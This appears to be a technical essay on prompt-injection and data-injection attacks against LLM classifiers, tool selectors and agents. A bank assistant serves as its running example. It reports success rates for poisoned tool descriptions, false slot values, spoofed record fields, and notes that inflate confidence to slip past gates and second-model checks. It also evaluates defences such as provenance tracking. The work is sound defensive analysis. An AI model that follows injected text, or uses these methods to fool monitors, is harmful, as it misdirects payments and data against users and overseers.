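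StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to prioritise legitimate instructions over injected ones, both failed to stop ToolHijacker. One version of the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time against StruQ. This kind of defence may fit the problem poorly because the model is supposed to choose tools by their descriptions, so a description that makes its tool sound ideal is hard to dismiss as a misplaced instruction. A perplexity filter that wrongly flagged under 1% of benign descriptions missed 86% of the malicious ones from the same version of the attack.

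#### Ordinary competition

In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a legitimate company that wants more traffic for its tool, which competes with four others that do the same job, such as weather forecasting. The company may change only its own tool's name and description, and it sees usage statistics from the marketplace. Sneh and colleagues tested 50 real tools across ten tasks, with 100 requests per task. If the models had no preference, each tool would get 20% of the requests for its task.

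The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's tool. The "fixed endorsement" is a short passage of praise and unsupported claims of popularity, the same for every tool. The last two columns show ToolTweak's results when the agent first rewrites every description in neutral language.

| Model | No attack | Fixed endorsement | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, descriptions rewritten | The same, attacker adapts |
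|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 69% | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19% | 76% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 89% | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 56% | 49% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 61% | 46% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 38% | 34% | 27% | 34% |

The ToolTweak figures use the best of several rounds for each tool, which slightly overstates the attack's effectiveness. The fixed endorsement still did better on five of the six models, without any search. A model that treats a popularity claim in a tool's description as true is easy to influence.

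Rewriting the descriptions nearly cancelled the effect of the endorsement on some models, cutting it from 89% to 23% on Grok 3 Mini. Rewriting worked less well against ToolTweak, perhaps partly because it left the tools' names unchanged. Sneh and colleagues found that two otherwise identical tools had very different selection rates when their names differed only in a final "1" or "2".

Some choices in this experiment are not errors. If five weather services are equally good, a user who gets the attacker's service still gets a forecast, and the attacker harms the other four companies. The choice becomes dangerous when the chosen tool also does something else. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) points out that an agent generally can't check what a tool has done beyond reading the message the tool returns.

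A description can also affect what the agent sends to a tool. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) describes attacks that change the arguments, which are the agent's equivalent of slot values. A similar earlier attack succeeded up to 81.2% of the time, but only 31% when its descriptions had to be short. A length limit is easy to enforce, but 31% is still a high success rate for an attack on payments.

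#### A fixed list with untrusted descriptions

These results show that the design argument depends on the developer knowing what each declared action does. A fixed list limits the attacker to those actions, but when an outsider supplies one of them, the outsider's code determines what happens after the system chooses it. The system can pass every check on the label and still do something that nobody at the bank approved.

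The bank's original assistant doesn't have this problem, because the bank's staff wrote all five intents and the code behind them. If the bank then let insurers and budgeting services add their own options, any of those companies could write a description that draws in requests meant for another, without changing any customer's message. The same presumably applies to a system that chooses among outside agents by reading their descriptions, although these experiments tested only tools.

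Reviewing each description once isn't enough if the provider can change it later. Shi and colleagues note that a malicious tool can alter its description after an agent has approved it. The bank could avoid this by writing the names and descriptions itself and storing them in its own code. An outside company could then offer a service but couldn't influence when the model chooses it, though the bank would still have to trust the service itself.

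## Experiments on extracted values

Extraction is the weaker half of a classifier-only design because developers can rarely list every acceptable value in advance. The bank can list its five intents, but not every name, address, amount or search phrase its customers will need. Its code can reject any unlisted intent, but it may be able to check only the postcode of a street address, and any text is a valid search phrase. Slots also carry most of the information that an attacker could pass through the bank's assistant.

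Intent labels and extracted values also depend on the text in different ways. Many words in a message can point to its intent, so a model can misread one and still choose correctly, whereas a surname or an account number usually appears in only one place. Studies of older dialogue systems measured this difference without any attacker.

### Typing errors and rewording

In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) tested BERT-based models on two standard datasets, ATIS (air travel requests) and SNIPS (voice assistant commands). They altered the test messages in seven ways common in real traffic, such as abbreviations, misspellings and synonyms. On average, intent accuracy fell by 13.5% and the F1 score for slots fell by 18.9 points. F1, measured here from 0 to 100, drops when a model misses values or returns wrong ones.

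Much of the drop in those averages comes from typing everything in capitals, which cut the slot score on SNIPS from about 97 to 5. Misspellings allow a fairer comparison. They changed intent accuracy by no more than 0.2 points but lowered the slot score by 8.6 points on ATIS and 5.1 on SNIPS, even though most of the misspelled words weren't part of a value. Slots are not always the more fragile output under ordinary noise, however. On ATIS, paraphrases lowered intent accuracy by 18.6% and the slot score by only 3 points. The model had learned to link intents to single words, so replacing "flight" with "plane" could change the predicted intent.

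In *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested only slots, using requests about hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions. The F1 score was 95.8 on clean text, 88.1 on paraphrases, 82.1 on text with speech recognition errors and 64.3 on text with typing errors. The researchers suggest that the model relied too heavily on the words of the value itself, which typing errors damage most, and too little on the surrounding sentence.

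In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019) counted a request about the weather or an alarm as correct only if the model got the intent and every slot right. Accuracy fell from 87.1% on the original test messages to 29.2% on reworded ones. But they had kept only the rewordings that changed the model's predicted intent, so 29.2% is the accuracy on hard cases, not what ordinary users would experience.

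Training on noisy text helped. Sengupta and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by training a single model on all the kinds of noise together. Einolghozati and colleagues raised accuracy on their hard cases to only 41.3%, and accuracy on the original messages fell by 3.5 points. All these models were far smaller than current language models, so the figures are weak evidence of today's error rates. Noise also isn't designed to produce a particular result. A typing error may make a model miss the name of a city, but it won't replace a payee with the typist's account.

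### Values that attack the program receiving them

An attacker can fill a slot with text that the receiving program treats as part of a command, or with an ordinary value that is false. Developers have good defences against injected commands, but those defences don't stop false values.

Databases provide the best-studied examples of the first. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) demonstrated attacks on six commercial applications that translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues examined LangChain, a toolkit that lets a chatbot answer questions by having a language model write the query. They built a job-listings site whose chatbot had permission to read and change every table.

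They ran each of seven attacks 30 times on GPT-3.5. Three attacks targeted chatbots with LangChain's standard prompt, which didn't forbid anything, and the other four targeted chatbots with a prompt that added restrictions. In two of those four, the attacker planted text in a database record, which the chatbot read later while helping someone else. LangChain offers one type of chatbot that runs a single query and another that can run several. Every attack succeeded every time on each type it was tried on, except for one that worked 60% of the time on the multi-query type. The attacks also worked on all the other models that could write valid queries.

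A classifier-only design can avoid this risk because the model doesn't have to write the query. In the action-selector pattern described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the developer can write the query in advance and leave placeholders for the model to fill with extracted values. If the code sends these values to the database separately from the query, the usual protection against SQL injection applies, whatever the values contain. Pasting them into the query text removes that protection.

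The same applies to other programs. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe eight familiar web vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach through a language model. They cite documented cases for five, including those involving database queries, shell commands and page templates, and construct the other three by analogy. They conclude that the model usually passes the attacker's text to a program that already accepted input with too few checks, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

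Their own experiment used a web application in which an attacker tries to make the server send requests it shouldn't. Susceptibility to this attack varied substantially across seven models. A developer who relied on one model's resistance might therefore lose that protection by switching models, whereas a fix in the receiving program would still work.

One of their documented cases also shows why code should check a value after the model returns it and before another program uses it. Someone sent DeepSeek's chatbot a piece of hostile code in encoded form. The model decoded it, and the chat page ran the result in the user's browser. A filter that searched incoming messages for code could easily have missed it, because the code wasn't readable until the model decoded it.

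Even a well-built query can fetch the wrong record. If the bank's assistant had a slot for a customer number and the model filled it with another customer's number, the database would look it up as usual, since the number contains no command. Only restricting the session to the logged-in customer's data would prevent the disclosure.

### Values that are well formed but false

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. An attacker has added a false correction to the transaction data that changes the total. The agent chooses the right tool and colleague but sends the wrong amount.

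Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, measured this kind of attack separately from prompt injection. In what they call data injection, the attacker supplies content, such as a phishing link or false information, that the agent uses while doing what the user asked. The attacker doesn't tell the agent to do anything. The table shows the share of tasks on which each attack succeeded in their version of AgentDojo, whose tasks include messaging, email, travel and banking.

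| Model | Prompt injection | Data injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.0% | 34.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the best at ignoring instructions, but it had no comparable advantage against false data. On a second benchmark, which involves managing files, data injection succeeded on 79% to 89% of tasks.

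An attack could count as successful in these rates once the attacker's data reached part of an operation that the attacker had no right to control, such as the body of an email. Sending a colleague a summary of a false news story would count, so the rates don't measure how often somebody would lose money.

Kim and colleagues also built a defence that hides untrusted values behind placeholders, tracks them, and alerts the user when one is about to enter a sensitive operation. It reduced both columns to 0%, but they counted every alert as a successful defence because the user might refuse. A user who approves everything would get much less protection. With GPT-4o, the defended agent raised about 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task and completed 62% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the undefended agent.

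#### Reading the wrong field

A later study, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used a task closer to what a classifier-only design does. The researchers gave models structured records, such as an email with separate fields for sender, subject and body. The attacker could write only in a free-text field, and formatted the text to look like part of the record's structure. The researchers then asked the models simple questions, such as who had sent the email.

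Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, returned the attacker's value in 31% to 43% of cases when the records were in JSON, a common data format. An ordinary program would have read the true sender, because it follows exact rules about where each field ends. Even imitations that such a program would reject as invalid fooled the models.

This suggests an easy improvement. If a value already has a field of its own, code should read it, and the model should extract only what appears in prose. The bank has no reason to ask a model who sent an email or which customer is logged in.

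Choi and colleagues also tested a full agent, running on GPT-5.2, in AgentDojo. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, while planted false data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. The model had apparently become very good at ignoring the benchmark's planted instructions, but not at telling which data to trust. Only nine of the 108 false-data attacks involved banking, so 49.1% is not a reliable estimate for attacks on payments.

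They then added various defences, none of which let more than 0.7% of the instruction attacks through. Their results against false data were much worse:

| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| A filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| A model that checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| A plan that the agent makes in advance | 40.7% |
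| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% |
| A separate model that extracts values and has no tools | 25.0% |
| Written rules about what each tool may receive | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where every value came from | 0% |

The filter flagged none of the 108 attacks because they contained no instructions for it to detect. Fixing the plan in advance did little because the attacks could succeed without changing it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already warned that even when an email assistant's sequence of actions is fixed, untrusted text can still influence who receives the message and what it contains.

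The separate extractor matters most here because it is the closest match in the table to a classifier-only design. It could not take actions, but it still returned false values, which the rest of the system then used.

Random suffixes give each field a name that the attacker can't predict. In the simple extraction test on JSON, they cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less. They did worse with the agent because some attacks added a whole false item to a list, such as an extra transaction, and the agent included it in a total. A false claim about a double charge has the same form, which is one more reason for the bank to rely on its ledger.

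Only strict tracking stopped everything, and it was expensive. The agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks with it and 86.5% without it.

#### Which values can code protect?

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiments, offers a useful way to separate the values that code can protect from those it can't. It sets out four properties that a secure agent needs, two of which directly concern slots.

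Data flow integrity means that the values passed to a tool respect rules about where they came from and where they may go. For example, a developer can allow emails only to addresses on a trusted list. That rule holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. Judgment integrity means that a decision stays the same when an attacker adds text that has no bearing on the right answer. If *q* is the user's request, *d* is the data the model must read and δ is the added text, the model's decision *J* should satisfy

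*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

The payee of a bill falls under the first property, because the bank can require it to come from a trusted source. But if a slot holds the compensation a customer deserves for poor service, the model has to work out the amount from her complaint, which is the same text she would use to manipulate the model. Tracking can show that the figure came from an untrusted message, but the bank already knew that. Qu and colleagues find that no existing defence guarantees judgment integrity, and the arguments written for Jev exploited this same gap.

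Even the first property depends on the code that enforces it. CaMeL, the system in the last row of the table above, tracks the origin of values, and Qu and colleagues rate it as fully enforcing data flow integrity. In its normal mode, though, it let 23.1% of the data attacks through. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that removed the "untrusted" label from values when the quarantined model extracted them.

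### Three checks on a payee

Suppose the bank adds an intent for paying bills. A customer attaches an invoice and asks the assistant to pay Hill Plumbing. The model reads both and fills the payee slot with a name and an account number. Before paying, the code can check three things about that payee.

**Is the format valid?** The code checks that the value has the 14 digits of a British sort code and account number, so it rejects a fragment of a database command. This check should come first, since the next one sends the value to a database. But the format check accepts any number of the right length, including the account of whoever forged the invoice.

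The code checks whether the payee's account is among those the customer has already saved. This blocks payments to any other account, whatever the model outputs. It also stops her from paying someone new, such as a plumber, so she has to add new payees outside the assistant, with a proper confirmation. If the assistant could add them itself, an attacker would only need to manipulate it successfully twice instead of once.

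The code checks whether the customer named the payee by comparing the payee's name with the words she typed. This catches a wrong choice among her saved payees, such as her landlord instead of the plumber. The code has to keep her message separate from the invoice and do the comparison itself, because a model that has read the invoice may also be misled about whether she named the payee.

| What the model puts in the payee slot | Format | On her list | Named by her |
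|---|---|---|---|
| "Hill Plumbing", with a piece of a command as the account number | Stopped | Stopped | Passes |
| "Hill Plumbing", with a stranger's account number | Passes | Stopped | Passes |
| Her landlord's name and account | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
| The wrong one of two saved payees called Hill | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A fraudster's account that she saved as "Hill Plumbing" | Passes | Passes | Passes |

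The second row shows why the right name alone isn't enough, since a forged invoice can pair it with the wrong account number. It would be safer for the code to take only the name, find the matching account in her saved payees and ignore the number on the invoice. The code would then choose from a short list instead of accepting any account number, so the attacker could no longer introduce their own.

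The third check will also reject honest requests. If the customer writes only "please pay the attached bill", she hasn't named anyone, and the bank has to ask her. The question should show the name and account from the bank's own records, because the attacker may have deceived the model into writing a false description. When Choi and colleagues demonstrated their attack on a coding agent, the agent's request for approval described the attacker's suggestion as coming from the project's maintainer.

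The last two rows pass every check. If two saved payees are called Hill, the bank can detect that both match and ask which she meant. It can do much less about the fraudster who convinced her last month that the plumber had changed banks, because she saved the account herself and has now asked to pay it. A human clerk following the same three rules would make the payment too.

None of these checks covers the amount. If someone alters the invoice from 400 pounds to 4,000, the payee is still correct and all three checks pass, much as in the team dinner example. The ledger can't confirm the amount of a new bill, and the bank's only other source is the customer, who may have taken the figure from the same invoice.

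## Experiments on checks that try to catch a wrong label

The bank can compare a payee with the customer's saved payees, but it has no record of the correct label for each message, which is why it needs the model. Schema validation doesn't help, because a hijacked answer is still a label from the list. Code that checks for wrong labels has to rely on indirect signs, such as low confidence, two answers that disagree, or a decision that changes when the code removes someone's comments.

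### Confidence gates

A confidence gate holds a decision for review when the model's top probability is below a threshold. The developer can set the threshold without examples of attacks by running the model on ordinary inputs and choosing a value that holds only a tolerable share of them.

Yao and colleagues set the threshold using 100 clean news articles and a limit of 5% false alarms. They put it at the fifth least confident of the 100 answers, so only the four below it raise an alarm. On the three systems they reached through a provider's API, the threshold was a top probability of 0.62 to 0.70. The gate then held back 4% of the clean answers to 200 new articles, which was within the limit.

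Hijacked answers tend to be less confident than clean ones. Yao and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hijacked answer is less confident than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Over all fifteen attacked versions of each article, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90 on four of the five systems. On the fifth, open-bosun, it was 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance.

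The gate stopped few of the hijacks, even though those four values look good. The table covers the plain editors' note and the "certain" note, which added a claim of certainty.

| System | Note | Median top probability of hijacks | AUROC | Hijacks the gate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Plain | 0.68 | 0.91 | 67% |
| Kimi-K3 | Plain | 0.73 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Plain | 0.79 | 0.80 | 70% |
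| gpt-6-luna | Certain | 0.96 | 0.79 | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | Certain | 0.99 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Certain | 0.99 | 0.70 | 100% |

The figures for the plain note are imprecise because a few uncertain articles determine the threshold. The 95% intervals run from 21% to 100%, and the estimates across four similar runs range from 42% to 76%. The result for the certain note is much more precise, at 92% to 100% in both runs that used it.

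#### How good ranking and poor blocking coexist

Suppose the bank sends its model 100 honest messages. Ninety get a label with a probability of 0.99. The other ten are unclear, and their top probabilities run from 0.45 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05. An attacker's hijacks all get a label with a probability of 0.82.

Each hijack is less confident than 92 of the 100 honest answers, so the AUROC is 0.92. But the gate's threshold is 0.65, the confidence of the fifth least confident honest answer, and every hijack passes. The AUROC is high because most honest answers are nearly certain, while the threshold depends only on the few that aren't.

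To catch these hijacks, the bank would have to move the gate above 0.82 and hold 8 honest messages in every 100. That 8% is 1 − AUROC, which is no coincidence. Catching a hijack means also holding every clean answer that is less confident than it, and apart from ties the average share of such answers is

1 − AUROC

For the certain note, this is between 21% and 30% of the clean answers to the same articles. Few businesses would send that much legitimate traffic to staff. Doubling the false-alarm limit to 10% didn't help against the texts that Yao and colleagues found by searching. On the three API-served systems, 99% to 100% of eligible articles still ended in a hijack that passed the gate.

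The attacker can also roughly control how confident the model will be. When a note asked gpt-6-luna for a particular probability, raising the requested value from 0.5 to 1 raised the median probability of the attacker's topic from 0.72 to 0.98, across the 83 articles that the note hijacked at every requested value. Even just stating that the label was certain, without requesting a probability, raised the share of missed hijacks to between 67% and 92%.

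On open-bosun, answers hijacked by searched text had a median top probability of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for clean answers, so a gate that holds low-probability answers would have held clean ones first.

How well low confidence identifies hijacked answers also depends on the task. AUROCs were 0.81 to 1.00 on the easy encyclopedia entries but 0.44 to 0.75 on the Yahoo Answers questions, where confidence is often low even without an attack. A bank that tested a gate on simple balance requests would therefore learn little about how well it works on refund disputes.

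#### The same gate on Jev

Hu and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.8, taken from one of TypeSafe AI's own examples. They applied it to Choice and Score questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. On unattacked inputs, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the gate and none was wrong. Under attack, 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong. The share of attacked requests that ended in a wrong decision with no human review was therefore

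0.587 × 0.235 ≈ 0.138

or 13.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut this to about 3%, but then only 37.7% of the attacked requests avoided review.

This seems far better than the results on news articles, partly because the average includes weak attacks, such as reordering the options. When the attacker used a command, a fake administrator's notice or an invalid argument, 82% to 98% of the answers that passed the gate were wrong. The attack's search also stopped once an answer was wrong by a small margin, whereas an attacker who knew about the gate would keep searching for a more confident wrong answer.

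Wang and colleagues tried nearly the same gate against their attacks using comments that add no facts. It held 48 of 75 successful attacks (64%), but it also held 26% of Jev's correct decisions on records with no comments. When they reran the attack with the gate in place, successful attacks fell only from 21 to 13 out of 60.

#### Separate detectors

A developer could instead use a separate program that scores incoming text for prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several of these detectors had high AUROCs but did poorly when false alarms had to be rare.

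An overall accuracy check can hide a detector's weakness on attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured calibration error, the gap between a detector's stated probabilities and how often it is right. The detector Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.062 over a whole test set but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The overall figure was presumably low because most of the inputs were harmless. Another detector, ProtectAI-v2, flagged 46% of a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. A customer who asks a bank to "ignore my previous message" could easily set off such a detector.

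### Asking a second model

If two models each mislabel 10% of messages and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%. An application could therefore have two models label each message and hold any message on which they disagree.

An attack breaks the assumption that two models err independently, because both read the same hostile text. Yao and colleagues found that when the certain note hijacked one of the three API-served systems on an article, each of the other two also chose the attacker's topic 99% to 100% of the time. A majority vote among routers failed to stop rerouting for the same reason.

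Asking the same model a second time in different words did no better. The second version shuffled the topics and gave them new codes, and the model still chose the attacker's topic for every hijacked article. Yao and colleagues then combined the two signals in one gate, which raised an alarm if the answers differed or confidence was low. It missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. They couldn't set the combined gate on gpt-6-luna because the two phrasings disagreed on 7 of the 100 clean articles, which already exceeded the 5% limit.

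These tests used only the certain note, which works on almost every article. A second model should help more against a weaker attack. The plain note hijacked fewer than half as many articles on Kimi-K3 as on gpt-6-luna, so Kimi-K3 can't have repeated more than about half of gpt-6-luna's wrong answers. Comparing models probably catches careless attackers, but it requires a second call for every message.

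### Warning the model

Many developers try to prevent the wrong label in the first place by changing the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on Jev:

- The instruction defence tells the model that the outside comments are unverified opinions and must not change its answer.
- Delimiting puts special symbols around the comments.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the comments with a symbol, so that the outside text looks different all the way through.
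- The sandwich defence repeats the task after the comments.

They first replayed the 75 sets of comments that had changed Jev's decision when there was no defence. Then they ran the attack again on a smaller set of items, letting it adapt to each defence. The last row is for a filter that asks Jev whether the comments reinterpret the question's standard, and discards them if the answer is yes.

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Adaptive successes, without and with the defence |
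|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 55% | 20 and 14 of 59 |
| Delimiting | 57% | 20 and 14 of 59 |
| Datamarking | 49% | 21 and 16 of 60 |
| Sandwich | 41% | 21 and 13 of 59 |
| Filter for reinterpreted standards | 65% | 21 and 8 of 60 |

The replay figures overstate how well the defences work, since Wang and colleagues had tuned the replayed comments to an undefended model and almost any change to the prompt might stop them working. Against the adaptive attack, the four prompt defences prevented between a quarter and two fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The filter did better, but in six of its eight failures the attack had switched to another kind of argument.

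The prompt defences had little effect on Jev's accuracy on clean questions. It answered 219 of 300 correctly without them and between 214 and 220 with them. But the best defence for one model may not suit another. Datamarking was the strongest of the four on the smallest version of Kev and the weakest on the largest. On strands-decider, the instruction defence blocked 2 of 57 replayed attacks.

#### Why warnings work better against commands

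Delimiting and datamarking come from spotlighting, a 2024 technique whose early results were much better. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), spotlighting's developers reported that it cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 50% to below 2%. They also warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

The difference seems to lie in what the attacker writes. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) tested prompt defences on ordinary language models that label spam, toxic comments and film reviews. Some attacks used commands. Another used no commands, but gave the model false criteria for the label and an argument from them to the wrong answer.

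On reviews, a combination of stock commands changed every correct answer from Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. A warning in the instructions cut the share to 1.6%. The false criteria changed 93.9% of answers without the warning and 94.4% with it. On spam, the same commands still succeeded 67.8% of the time despite the warning, which again made no difference to how often the false criteria succeeded.

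Liu and colleagues also tested models trained with StruQ and SecAlign to favour the developer's instructions. The false criteria changed 47% to 59% of the StruQ model's answers. They changed fewer of the SecAlign model's answers on toxic comments (15%) and reviews (23%), but not on spam (55%). Training seems to give some protection against arguments, but how much depends heavily on the task.

The division between commands and arguments isn't perfect. One attack in the same study used a long passage that led gradually to a command, and it changed every answer of a small Qwen model regardless of the prompt defence used. Persuasion can also fail. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

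In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) used an automated search to find short strings of words, neither commands nor much of an argument, that change Jev's answers on many documents. They also warned Jev that the content was untrusted and that it should ignore any instructions inside it, but the warning didn't weaken the effect of five of the nine strings.

A possible alternative is to monitor the model's internals. Liu and colleagues found that models' attention to the developer's instructions dropped when false criteria were present, and that attacked inputs could still be distinguished from clean ones, although the difference was smaller than for commands. As with confidence, the fact that the two groups can be told apart is weak evidence of how many attacks a usable threshold would stop. Monitoring also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service don't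 have.

### Renaming the labels

An attacker who asks for the label "negative" may fail if the model has to answer "bad" or "dog" instead. The application shows the model a few examples with the new names and translates its answers back. Li and Shan's records of attacked film reviews cover eight pairs of new names.

In seven of the nine model configurations, at least one pair raised accuracy. But Li and Shan identified the best pair for each configuration after seeing the results, which a developer can't do. Four of the pairs had some connection with sentiment, such as "good" and "bad" or "heaven" and "hell", and their average accuracy was higher than that of the ordinary names in only three configurations. The changes ranged from a gain of 13 percentage points to a loss of 48. The largest loss came with labels made of punctuation marks, which lowered one model's accuracy from 49% to 2%.

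Even the gains may not be protection. Write *C* for accuracy on clean reviews and *L* for the accuracy that the attack takes away. The change in accuracy under attack is then

(*C*ₙₑw − *C*ₒₗd) + (*L*ₒₗd − *L*ₙₑw)

The first bracket measures whether the new names make the task easier or harder for everyone, and only the second measures resistance to the attack. The records contain no clean results with matching examples, so nobody can separate the two effects.

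The attack also never used the new names. An attacker could guess "good" and "bad", or avoid names and argue that the reviewer enjoyed the film. The second phrasing in Yao and colleagues' experiment was in effect a stronger test. The topics had new codes there too, but the model could match the attacker's description of a topic to the right code, and the certain note still worked every time.

### The Provenance Gate

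All these defences let the model read the attacker's text and then try to limit or detect its effect. Wang and colleagues propose the Provenance Gate, which makes the final decision using a model call that doesn't include that text. It only works if the application can identify who wrote each part of the input.

Suppose the bank uses a model to decide refund disputes. The record contains the customer's claim and the relevant ledger entries. Bank staff can add notes, which count as authorised. The shop can add comments, which don't. The gate works as follows:

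1. The application labels each addition as authorised or unauthorised when it arrives.
2. It asks the model to decide from the record and the authorised notes alone. Wang and colleagues call the answer the trusted decision.
3. It acts on the trusted decision. If the model had decided differently with the shop's comments included, the gate holds that change and reports it.
4. If the staff notes have changed the decision, the gate checks the answer to a further question, sent in the same request as step 2, about whether the notes change the facts or the rule. A change of rule goes to a person. So does a trusted answer that lies exactly on the boundary between two decisions.

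This takes at most one extra call. If there are no staff notes, it takes none, because the application already has the model's decision from before any comments arrived.

A cheaper version would repeat the question only when the comments seemed to have changed the answer, but it can miss an attack. If a staff note says that the shop has admitted the mistake, the right decision may change from "refuse" to "pay". A simultaneous comment from the shop could lead the model to answer "refuse" anyway, and the application would not repeat the question because the answer would appear unchanged.

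#### Why no comment can change the result

Let *s*₀ be the record, *A* the authorised additions, *U* the unauthorised ones and *q* the question. *M* is the model, and ⊕ means adding text to the record. The gate's output depends on only two calls:

output = *g*(*M*(*s*₀, *q*), *M*(*s*₀ ⊕ *A*, *q*))

The second call includes the question about facts and rules. *U* doesn't appear in either call, so replacing it with any other text leaves the output the same. This proof holds for any model and any comment, however persuasive. By the earlier bit count, the shop's comments contribute zero bits to the decision. They can still trigger a report of a held change, so an attacker could waste the time of staff who investigate every report.

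The proof doesn't show that the decision is right. If the model gets the case wrong from the record alone, the gate returns the wrong answer. Jev got 80 of the 300 clean test questions wrong.

In the replay test, the gate blocked all 75 attacks on Jev and every successful attack on the five other models. This result was almost guaranteed because Wang and colleagues attacked only decisions that the model got right without the comments, so removing the comments would restore the right answer, apart from small random variations. In one of the 75 cases, the answer without the comments lay on a boundary, and the gate sent the case to a person.

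A more informative test is whether the gate lets legitimate changes through. Wang and colleagues added one authorised change of fact to each of their 18 rule-based records. The gate accepted all of these changes with Jev, but wrongly held 45.5% of them with the smallest version of Kev, because that model often misclassified a new fact as a new rule. A weak model therefore creates extra work for staff but doesn't let the attack succeed.

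#### Assumptions and costs

The proof requires the model to give the same answer to the same input, which Jev does only approximately. More importantly, it requires every label of origin to be correct. If an attacker gets text into the record itself, as Xu and colleagues' attacks did, the gate treats that text as trusted. The same happens if someone takes over a staff account or a member of staff pastes the shop's comments into an authorised note.

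The guarantee also prevents useful comments from having any effect. If the shop truthfully says that it returned the money last week, the gate ignores the comment. Wang and colleagues suggest sending such comments to an authorised reviewer, who can check them and add the facts to the case. For a returned payment, the bank's code could do this using the ledger. For many other claims, a person would have to read the comment and would therefore be exposed to the attacker's arguments.

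The gate meets Qu and colleagues' condition of judgment integrity for labelled comments, but only by ignoring relevant comments along with irrelevant ones. This is reasonable when the application could do without the comments, but much less so when the process exists to hear both sides.

#### When the untrusted text is the input

The gate can't help when the untrusted text is what the model has to classify. A spam filter can't make a second decision without the email, because it would have nothing to classify. The same is true of comment moderation and of Yao and colleagues' news articles, where one author may have written both the article and the false note at the end.

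The application could try to remove only the suspicious sentences, but something would have to identify them. If a model does that, the attacker can try to mislead that model too. Treating the whole message as authorised doesn't help either, because the gate then trusts everything in it.

Both cases occur in the bank's assistant. When a customer types a request and attaches an invoice, the code can choose the intent from her typed words alone, so nothing in the invoice can turn a balance request into an account closure. But the invoice may be the only source for the amount, so the model has to read it to fill that slot. In a refund dispute, the gate keeps out text from the shop but lets in the customer's claim, because there is no dispute to decide without it. The customer is also the person with the most to gain from misleading the model.

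## How much harm a wrong label can do

A refund paid to a thief does more harm than a balance request that opens the wrong screen, but both count as one error in a hijack rate. The harm depends on what the code does with the model's answer. Developers can read that code, so they can often limit the damage before they know how often an attack would succeed.

### The most that one answer can cost

Suppose an attacker controls the model completely and can choose any label on the list and any values for the slots. The loss still can't exceed that of the worst action the code would carry out in that session without a further check. If *A* is the set of those actions and *L*(*a*) is the loss from action *a*, then

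loss from one answer ≤ max *L*(*a*), for *a* in *A*

The hijack rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the limit holds for any model and any attack. The limit depends on the same two conditions as the guarantee against undeclared actions.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the same limit on harm for agents in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. The article equates the impact of an injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

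In the article, David C describes the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged person tricks into acting for them. David C argues that no mitigation will fully prevent this in language models, and so recommends using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do, rather than relying on keeping hostile text away from the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

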